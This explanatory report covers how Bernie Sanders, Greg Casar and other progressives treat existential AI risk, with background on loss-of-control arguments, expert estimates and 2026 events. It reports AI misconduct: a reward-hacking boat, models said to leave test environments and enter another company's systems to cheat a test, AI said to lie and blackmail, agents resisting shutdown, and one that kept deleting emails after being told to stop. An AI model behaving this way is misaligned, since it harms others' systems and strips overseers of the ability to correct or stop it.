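# Progressive Politicians, Writers and Union Leaders Who Take Existential AI Risk Seriously

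## What existential risk from AI means and why it divides the left

Some progressive politicians, writers and union leaders, most of them American, warn that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or kill everyone. They also make the usual left-wing complaints that AI will destroy jobs and enrich only a handful of companies. The best known are Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont; Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas; Randi Weingarten, who heads the American Federation of Teachers; and the journalist Garrison Lovely. "Progressive" here covers the left of the Democratic Party and its counterparts abroad, including democratic socialists and most labor-movement leaders.

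Other people on the left think the warning is false, exaggerated, or useful mainly to the companies that build AI. These skeptics and the concerned progressives agree about much else, including who owns AI and who is likely to be harmed by it. The dispute began among researchers, before many politicians took an interest.

### The basic idea

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. If machines made every important decision and people could never regain control, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

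Most of the worry is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

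A machine can end up pursuing something its makers never intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote with a colleague, describes a program trained to play Coast Runners, a boat-racing computer game. Its makers wanted it to finish the race quickly, and to help it learn, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The program stopped racing and went in circles, hitting the same green blocks over and over, according to DeepMind researchers (2020). The software had no bug, but its makers had rewarded the wrong behavior.

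Anyone could switch the boat off, but the fear is about a system capable enough to predict that its makers might switch it off and that it would then collect no points. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, lays out the reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that people can build machines far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power, perhaps fairly soon. Unless somebody ensures that such a machine's goals match human interests, it may acquire very different ones. Nearly any goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep running, to gather resources and, while it is still weak, to hide its goals. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the part about goals.

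People can reject this argument at several points. Bengio's panel names three conditions for loss of control: a system must have the necessary abilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the chance to do so. In February 2026 the panel saw early signs of the abilities in laboratory tests, but not at a level that would let a system escape control. Some experts think AI will never reach that level, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

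### What the percentages are

Much of the public argument is about numbers, and the most quoted estimate comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In April 2025 he told CBS that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", but called this a "wild guess", as Nolan (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

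Hinton's figure is a personal judgment. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from records of past accidents, but there is no record of how civilizations fared after building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Listeners can conclude little more from the figure than that he considers the danger far from negligible and far from certain.

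The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor press this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can defend a probability with past cases or with a reliable theory of how the thing works, which is how astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither for AI and must rely on intuition. A good track record doesn't help much either, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting an event unlike any other. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent.

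Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such forecasts. That seems right if it means that no law should depend on whether the estimated risk is 5 or 15 percent. But it doesn't justify assuming the risk is zero, which is also a guess.

Surveys of researchers have the same problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Grace's team asked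 a separate group of 661 only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from a human failure to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that researchers' estimates are not settled.

Individual experts differ even more in their estimates of the chance of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same techniques as Hinton, below 0.01 percent. Some of this gap is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. "Doom" may mean that everyone dies or that machines rule, and the estimate may cover the next ten years or have no time limit. Estimates also depend on how fast AI is assumed to advance.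 For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about a milder event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave it a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI advances slowly and 10 percent if it advances rapidly.

Expert opinion on the risk also depends on which experts are asked, and it could be biased in both directions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, which may explain why some of them dismiss the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the opposite bias, because people who already find AI terrifyingly powerful are the most likely to go into AI research or forecast its dangers.

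### Two camps

By 2023 the people who studied AI's potential effects on society had largely split into two groups. Researchers in "AI ethics" worked on harms AI already does or is about to do, such as biased systems, faked images, lost privacy and the energy that data centers burn. Those in "AI safety" studied what happens when machines can compete with humanity for control. In a 2022 talk, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year at OpenAI, joked that the two communities "despise each other".

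The fight was mainly about attention. People in AI ethics complained that talk of extinction crowded out other concerns, and some suspected that this was its purpose. Häggström found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected equal hostility from both sides. He places himself mostly on the safety side, so his reading calls for some caution. He also notes that nobody had shown the total amount of attention to be fixed. Two early studies he cites suggest that alarm about extinction raised interest in present harms, though he calls neither conclusive.

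People on the left were already concerned with discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and pollution, so the researchers who documented AI's effects on them looked like natural allies. AI safety drew much of its support from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and effort where they do the most good and that had come to rank AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics said this preoccupation drew society's attention away from harms such as discrimination and the erosion of labor rights. The movement's largest donors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022 and whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

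Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped to start OpenAI in 2015 and said that the danger of AI was one of their reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects such remarks, including Altman's description of superintelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". People whose politics begin with distrust of concentrated wealth therefore tended to hear about extinction first from very rich men who were building the technology they warned about.

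### The public statements

Two documents published in the spring of 2023 spread the dispute beyond universities. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. Bengio and Musk both signed the letter, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months later.

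In May, the Center for AI Safety published the second document, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman and Amodei, whose companies were making frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, the programmer Jeremy Howard and Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that AI might one day go rogue, but thought that a person using it recklessly or maliciously would do similar damage much sooner, and that the industry's signers were best placed to use it to gain power and wealth. They also questioned whether the signers meant it, arguing that company heads who believed their present or next systems might kill everyone should close their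 data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. The three took the signers' failure to do so as a sign that most of them thought the danger was a long way off.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement about superintelligence alone, calling for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too. The other signatories were politically more mixed than in 2023, ranging from Susan Rice, who had served in the Obama and Biden administrations, to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The proposed prohibition was a pause, since it would end once those conditions were met, whereas a ban forbids a kind of system with no end date.

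### The events of 2026

Both sides of the left now cite events from the summer and early fall of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had left the isolated environment where it was testing them and gained access to another company's systems (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). According to OpenAI, the models did this to cheat on a test, so the case resembles the boat and its green blocks, except that this time the shortcut ran through another company's computers. Anthropic announced a similar failure at about the same time, and both companies paused some of their testing (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

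Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next day.

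Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend), then backed him publicly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records higher estimates from other researchers, including about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming nobody regulates or slows the work.

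Like Hinton's, these are judgments rather than measurements, even though they come from people who have seen unreleased models from the inside. They are better evidence about sincerity, which many on the left doubted. Leigh Phillips describes the split in the socialist magazine Jacobin, in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Sanders and Casar treated the summer's disclosures as grounds for a law, while others called the alarm "criti-hype", criticism that spreads a technology's exaggerated claims and so serves its sellers. The timing added to the second group's suspicion. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many people read Hubinger's post as an advertisement that used fear. That reading fits Coxon badly, because he gave up his equity to leave just before it might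 have made him rich, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Who takes the risk seriously

After a week like that one, almost any politician will say something grave about AI if a reporter asks, so one worried quotation is weak evidence of belief. The evidence is stronger when someone brings up extinction or loss of control unprompted, in a speech or article that could have covered only jobs and power bills, and stronger still when they repeat the warning after news coverage fades.

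Lazar and his colleagues asked the signers of 2023 what they proposed to do about the danger. A senator cannot close a data center but can introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and a union president can make the same demand in a resolution or testimony. The demand has to address the danger described, because many progressives want to stop new data centers over water use and electricity prices, and they could vote for a pause on AI without believing it might cause extinction.

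The strongest evidence that progressives take existential risk seriously is that they warn about it despite the personal consequences. They rarely lose money, but they often annoy allies who consider the subject a distraction or helpful to the industry, and they risk looking foolish to people whose good opinion matters to them. Left-wing politicians risked more by warning about extinction in 2023, when most people associated the idea with Musk and Altman, than in the weeks after Coxon resigned.

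## What Bernie Sanders has said about AI since 2025

Bernie Sanders has left a longer public record on AI than any other progressive concerned about it. He caucuses with the Democrats in the Senate and sought their presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. In 2025 and 2026 he was the senior minority member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and he came to AI through its work. In July 2025 he wanted AI to bring workers a shorter week, and by December 2026 he was asking Congress to ban superintelligence permanently.

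### 2025

Despite its title, Gizmodo's July 2025 interview, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI 'Doomsday Scenario' That Worries Top Experts*, is mostly about wages. Sanders said that workers had become far more productive over fifty years, that nearly all the gains had gone to companies and the people at the top, and that AI would probably repeat the pattern. He considered the technology itself neither good nor bad, and said "the most important issue" was who would benefit from it. He wanted people whose jobs became more productive to get a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. He also worried about people who spend their days talking to chatbots and grow lonelier.

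Sanders discussed loss of control late in the interview, when the interviewer asked whether he had spoken to executives or experts. He had just been on the phone with one of the world's leading authorities on AI, whom he would not name. "This is not science fiction," he said, adding that very knowledgeable people feared AI would come to dominate society. He spent a few sentences on this danger and proposed no way to deal with it. He said he tended to agree with the experts who predict mass unemployment, but on loss of control he mostly reported what others feared without giving his own opinion.

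In November, Sanders appeared with Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University in Washington. According to Combs in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, their conversation was largely about work. Hinton said that people who lost their jobs to AI as smart as they were would have no other jobs to go to. Sanders asked whether Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison were worried about massive unemployment, and Hinton said they should be but probably weren't.

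Sanders and Hinton must also have discussed superintelligence, because Sanders soon quoted Hinton on it in a Guardian opinion piece, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. Sanders listed questions that his staff intended to answer, starting with who should be in charge of the change, followed by jobs, democracy and privacy, human relationships, the environment and war. He then asked whether AI was "an existential threat to human control of the planet". He recalled HAL, the computer that rebels against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. That paragraph has about 90 words in an article of more than a thousand. He also mentioned this fear in his opening lines, but he gave no answer and proposed nothing beyond asking Congress to act.

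Sanders also raised the first question on the Senate floor. In the speech, which the progressive news site Common Dreams reported, he mainly asked who would be in charge of AI and whether Americans were comfortable leaving it to a few very rich men.

Sanders made his first specific demand on December 16, when he called for a national moratorium on building data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies need to train and run AI. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so, and that his reasons were employment and children's development. On CNN at the end of the month he again led with jobs, asking how people without work would "get an income to feed their families". The Independent reports that he also said he no longer found the science-fiction fear about AI so outrageous.

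### January to June 2026

In February Sanders went to California with Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, and met executives whom neither man would name. *'Slow this thing down'*, a report on their public event there, describes him repeating the call for a moratorium. He also met researchers on the trip and used what they told him in a long Senate speech on February 25.

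The Congressional Record (2026) prints that speech in full. Sanders mentioned superintelligence within the first minute or two, as something that "very knowledgeable people" feared. Then he asked who was pushing AI and who would get hurt, and spent most of the next stretch on jobs. When he returned to the subject he made the fear his own, saying he was "deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI". He gave these reasons:

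- Researchers had told him that the companies were building a plane while flying it and did not know what it would turn into.
- Hinton and others had told him there was a real chance of humans losing control.
- The people who make AI admit that they do not fully understand how it reaches its decisions.
- AI systems already lie, cheat and even blackmail, and in ten years they will be far smarter.

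This is a reasonable lay version of the case for loss of control, but it omits the most important step, which is explaining why a smart machine would want something its makers don't. Sanders spoke about 330 words on the subject, less than half as many as on jobs. He ended by promising a bill to halt new data centers, which would allow time to protect workers, make AI safe, and keep it from damaging the environment or raising power bills.

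He announced that bill on March 25 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York. His office's release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the moratorium as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

A month later Sanders defended it in the Wall Street Journal. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he asked six times how the country could rush forward. His reasons to hesitate were, in order, lost jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance, faked videos in politics, the strain on power and water, and leading scientists' warning that AI might wipe out humanity. On that last point, he quoted Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and cited the 2023 open letter that had asked for a six-month pause. Extinction was still last on his list and took up about 100 of some 750 words, but he now cited experts on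 it.

Sanders has sometimes discussed AI's threat to jobs separately from the risk of extinction. On April 16 he appeared with the heads of several large unions and asked how anyone could throw millions of people out of work without a plan. Shapero's account of the event, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, is about AI and jobs. Thirteen days later, Sanders held an event about the risk of human extinction from AI.

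That event, on April 29, was a panel at the Capitol that lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). It had four guests. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, organized the 2023 pause letter, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, initiated that year's one-sentence statement on extinction. Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on governing AI, joined by video from Beijing.

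*Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, published by the newsletter Pekingnology, includes a transcript of Sanders's opening remarks. He spoke briefly about jobs, children's mental health, privacy and elections, then said it was even more frightening that AI could become smarter than people and slip out of their control. He said the richest people in the world were "building a runaway train with no brakes". He quoted Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner. He also read out a deleted post in which David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had called artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) "a potential successor species". Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

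Sanders then asked the panel whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Tegmark thought Hinton was sugarcoating it. Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if nobody acted, and said Hinton's private figure was closer to 50 percent. Zeng agreed that nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe, but added that people could cause a catastrophe without it by misunderstanding the AI they already have. He also disagreed with Krueger about how superintelligence would probably treat people. AI learns from human behavior, so Zeng hoped people could teach it to be kind by behaving better. Xue said that governments had tried to cooperate, but that their efforts were scattered and too slow.

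Krueger explained the step that Sanders's February speech had left out. He said companies are building agents, programs that act on their own for long periods, but nobody can reliably give an agent the right goals. An agent with slightly wrong goals, he said, would resist being shut down. As a small example of an agent ignoring instructions, he described an AI that a Meta researcher had asked to tidy an inbox. It kept deleting emails after the researcher repeatedly told it to stop.

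That evening, Sanders asked for cooperation with China, on the model of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had agreed that nuclear war would be bad for both countries. On May 11, before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, Sanders's office released *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. Sanders wanted the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior.

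Sanders again said little about extinction in his June 22 floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). He called AI an "existential threat to humanity" in passing and later spent one sentence on Hinton's fear that it could escape control. He spoke mostly about ownership, arguing that tech companies had built AI from everyone's books, songs, code and conversations without paying for them, so the public should own half the stock of the largest AI companies and share in the profits. He also defended the data center moratorium, which critics had called crazy three months earlier and which 63 percent of Americans supported in a poll he cited.

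### Since August 2026

After disclosures that summer that AI models had left their test environments and entered other companies' computers, Sanders (2026) wrote on August 10 to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. His letter began with companies losing control of AI, then turned to its use in making new viruses and the risk of bioweapons. It did not mention jobs. For the first time, he asked for a halt to AI development itself rather than action on data centers: "Stop building machines that humans cannot control."

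The letter relies on commitments the companies had already made. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models advanced beyond its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI had each said they would stop development if a system reached a critical level of danger without adequate protections. Sanders said the time had come to honor these commitments and told the three men that the Senate would act if they did not. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) described him as "upping the ante" before the November elections and reported that his position on AI was shaping how some candidates talked about it.

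Two weeks later, on August 25, Sanders wrote to Vermonters asking for their views on AI. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters' views on AI, robotics technology* (Sanders, 2026), he again discussed the billionaires who own the technology and conceded that "nobody has any magical answers" to such new questions.

On September 3, Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had rules in place, and to ban superintelligence permanently. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argues that society should not let AI companies make their technology more powerful, because the heads of those companies admit that they do not fully understand it and that it is escaping their control. This argument does not mention jobs. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker,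 2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

On September 9, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction front-page news, Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) reported that Sanders had arranged a briefing with experts including Hinton. The following week he told an interviewer that the danger from AI was "probably greater" than that from nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater"* (2026), which also showed him and Steve Bannon at the same AI safety rally. In Fadel's (2026) NPR interview, *Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call'*, he said that Congress was finally paying attention.

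In a Senate floor speech on December 2, Sanders called AI a national emergency. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only a president can formally declare one and that no vote followed. Sanders's bill had not moved since September, but the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and he plans to bring it back in January.

In the speech, Sanders warned of lost jobs, eroded privacy, damage to democracy and harm to children. He also mentioned recent outages in banking and air travel that might be the start of worse breakdowns, though the Trump administration said these were not major coordinated attacks. He worried most about AI that is smarter than humans. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him as "increasingly terrified" of it and as seeing "a real possibility that AI could escape human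 control". If a toy injured children, he said, the government would investigate its maker, and if a restaurant made its customers sick, the state would close it. On the April panel, Tegmark had similarly said that a sandwich shop in Washington faced more regulation than an AI company.

| Date and occasion | What came first | Place of extinction or loss of control | What Sanders wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
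| July 2025, Gizmodo interview | Who gains from higher productivity | A few sentences near the end, as the fear of others | A 32-hour week at full pay |
| Late 2025, Guardian article | Who should be in charge | One paragraph, as the last question | Action by Congress, unspecified |
| February 25, 2026, Senate speech | Job loss, then who owns AI | A substantial passage, now as his own concern | A halt to new data centers |
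| April 2026, Wall Street Journal article | Jobs | Last of six harms | The same halt |
| April 29, 2026, panel | Jobs, briefly | Nearly the whole event | Cooperation with China |
| June 22, 2026, Senate speech | Jobs, then who owns AI | One sentence and a passing phrase | The same halt, and half of the largest AI companies in public hands |
| August 10, 2026, letter to executives | Loss of control | Nearly the whole letter | A voluntary pause |
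| September 3, 2026, announcement of the bill | Loss of control | Nearly the whole text | A pause by law and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| December 2, 2026, Senate speech | The economy and other present harms | The largest worry | Passage of that bill |

Between July 2025 and September 2026, Sanders went from asking for nothing about loss of control of AI to asking for a law aimed directly at it. His emphasis changed less steadily than his demands because it depended a good deal on the occasion. The union event was about work and the June speech was about a wealth fund, so neither is evidence that he changed his mind.

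### The same few owners

In nearly all these texts, Sanders links the threat to jobs with the risk of extinction by pointing to the few people paying for AI, including Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg and Ellison. In February he asked the Senate whether they were doing it out of concern for ordinary Americans, and answered, "Maybe, but I don't think so." He argues that they want wealth and power, and that nobody elected them. On this view, the people who will decide whether millions of workers keep their jobs are also deciding, for the same reasons, whether to build a machine that no one can control. In September he objected to leaving everyone's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

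He blames the same men for Congress's inaction. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the industry had spent more than $185 million by April to prevent regulation. In June he said that a corrupt campaign finance system was why Congress had passed no significant law on AI, whether to protect workers, children or humanity.

A voter who has never heard of alignment can follow this argument, since it relies only on the distrust of billionaires that Sanders has encouraged for decades. The argument is incomplete because public ownership would solve the problem if greed were its only cause, but Krueger's worry about an agent with slightly wrong goals applies just as much to a publicly owned laboratory. Sanders seems to recognize this, because he wants superintelligence banned everywhere, no matter who owns it.

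The profit motive matters to the extinction argument mainly because it makes companies hurry. In February, Sanders made the same point about countries, telling the Senate that nobody should want to win a race with China to eliminate millions of jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet.

### Weighing the record

Sanders does not claim technical knowledge. He told the Senate in February that he had failed physics in college, and in December that he was "not an expert" but listened to people who were. That is sensible for a senator, but much depends on which experts he chooses. All four guests on his April panel already believed that AI posed a grave danger, and the panel included no researchers who think the risk is remote. Sanders also steered his guests. After Zeng spent most of an answer on people misunderstanding today's AI, Sanders restated it as a concern that the technology "could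 escape us with calamitous impacts", and Zeng agreed. Sanders had been more even-handed in July 2025, when he mentioned that an expert he had spoken to the day before was not so worried.

Sanders has made some claims stronger in retelling them. Hinton's "wild guess" in 2025 was about machines taking over. On the panel, Sanders described a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would "wipe us out" and didn't mention that it was a guess. He also often cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expects the AI revolution to be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplies the two to claim a hundred times the impact, a figure no one has measured.

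More awkwardly, Sanders gets much of his evidence from the executives he attacks. In February he introduced the section on jobs by letting the owners speak "in their own words", and quoted Musk, Bill Gates, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, all of whom have reason to make AI sound powerful. He asked whether these men were exaggerating, conceded that perhaps they were, and said people should listen anyway. By December he was ready to cite executives on human survival too. Curi (2026), who saw the prepared remarks, reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* that his authorities on loss of control included Amodei, Musk and Meta's Alexandr Wang, alongside Hinton, Bengio and more than a thousand scientists. Sanders thus relies on Musk for evidence of AI's dangers while arguing that he is greedy and cannot be trusted with it.

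A person can be both, and an admission that hurts the speaker usually deserves more weight than a boast. But many on the left dispute that talk of extinction hurts AI companies. The August letter avoids this problem better than the speeches do, because in it Sanders treated the companies' statements as promises. He can ask Anthropic to keep its 2023 pledge whether or not Amodei meant it. The letter's weak spot is his claim that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold". The companies' pledges depended on specific levels of danger. As proof that the industry had reached them, Sanders cited the summer's incidents and a remark by the head of the CIA comparing AI to a doomsday device, but no test results.

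The speeches may not prove that Sanders believes in the risk, but they do show that he did not pick the subject up from the headlines. In the 2025 interview he was asked only whether experts shared his concerns, and he raised loss of control himself. He gave an entire evening to extinction in April 2026, almost three months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out, when there was little obvious advantage in doing so. Fox News accused him of "cozying up" to Chinese officials, the Washington Post's editorial page called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed letting any other nation set the standard for AI safety. The backlash was a real political downside, though criticism from Fox News and Bessent does a progressive senator from Vermont little harm at home.

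By the end of the year, the political incentives had changed. Opposition to data centers had helped decide the midterms, and Curi described the December speech as part of a playbook for the 2028 presidential race. A politician indifferent to extinction might have given that speech, but the April panel is much harder to explain that way.

Prepared texts are weaker evidence of conviction than conversation, because a senator's staff can reuse them. Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs appears in the Guardian article, the February speech and the Wall Street Journal article, and the June speech repeats much of the opening of the April panel. In these texts, Sanders cites Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction but gives none of his own. He also defended his bill in December without giving one. He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that some people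 would call him an alarmist, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." Someone could honestly say that whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 50 percent.

A conflict between his two concerns would be a harder test, and he may already have created one. The wealth fund he proposed in June would pay Americans a dividend from the stock of the big AI companies, about $1,000 a year each at first. He told the Senate that if the companies kept growing, the sums could grow enough to help guarantee everyone healthcare and housing. The bill he announced in September would forbid those companies to build what many of their investors are betting on. He might answer that the public's votes on the companies' boards would help keep them safe, but he did not say on either occasion what should happen to the dividend if the ban succeeds.

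## What other elected progressives have said, in the United States and abroad

Few other politicians on the left have gone as far as Sanders. Some also warn that people could lose control of AI. Others speak of catastrophe without describing how AI would cause one, and the rest talk only about jobs, monopoly, privacy, power bills or financial speculation. Politicians call almost anything serious "existential", so what they ask for, and what would satisfy them, is a better guide than their vocabulary to which group a politician belongs to.

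### Greg Casar

Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the September bill, is a former labor organizer who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in the House. Early in 2026 he told an interviewer that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). By this he meant siding with working people who suspect that AI will turn a few billionaires into trillionaires and leave millions "poorer, less safe and less free".

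His proposals at that time mostly dealt with the "poorer" part. Common Dreams describes a bill he wrote with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, to tax the biggest AI companies and spend the money on jobs for laid-off workers. Another of his bills would stop companies from using personal data to set a different price or wage for each person. According to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, he said in 2025 that Delta Air Lines already priced tickets this way, which the airline disputed.

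In those months, he came closest to raising loss of control in February, when news outlets reported that the Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on the use of its AI for surveillance and pilotless drones. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *‘Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act’* quotes his objection that this would put Americans' rights and lives "in the hands of unaccountable AI systems". But officials would be choosing to hand over those decisions and could take them back, so someone who thinks rogue AI is impossible could make the same objection.

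The summer's disclosures that AI models had broken into other companies' systems changed what Casar asked for. On August 10, the day Sanders wrote to three chief executives, Casar led 31 members of Congress in a letter to OpenAI and 23 in a letter to Anthropic, according to *Press Releases* (2026) from Casar's office. He wanted more information about what had happened, and on September 2 he complained that neither company had told him enough. He and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, also led a letter calling for hearings with the heads of AI companies.

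These letters show that dozens of Democrats considered the incidents serious, but not that the signers expect AI to escape permanently. A member worried only about hackers would also have had reason to sign. Casar was still presenting AI mainly as a civil liberties problem that week. In Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026), he said the foundational idea of the progressives' plan was that "you shouldn't lose your freedoms because of the development of AI", and he focused on privacy and government surveillance.

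When he and Sanders announced their bill on September 3, Casar said that superintelligence could "risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans" and that companies had gone in four years from the first ChatGPT to models too powerful to control properly. In a video reported by Common Dreams, he called the OpenAI breach an "unprecedented moment in the history of technology" and complained that neither Congress nor the president had done anything about it.

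Casar's most repeated line is that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Like Tegmark's sandwich shop, the comparison works because nobody thinks a food truck should set its own hygiene rules. He made the same argument against the companies' voluntary promises, saying that trusting firms to judge their own risks "is not how this works in any other industry". AI is harder to inspect than food, though. Health inspectors know what temperature kills bacteria, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a very capable AI system will stay under control. That may be a reason to stop building such systems, but it also means a new agency would have to invent many of the standards it enforced.

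Casar's simplest explanation of the danger is in Grabien's interview transcript *Dem Rep. Casar*. He said superintelligence is AI beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off", and that countries should prevent its spread as they did with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. His description is close to the definition of loss of control, but the result he described, grave harm to "our freedoms or our lives", is milder than extinction. The nuclear comparison is inexact because the main nonproliferation treaty let five countries keep their bombs, whereas Casar wants no country to have superintelligence.

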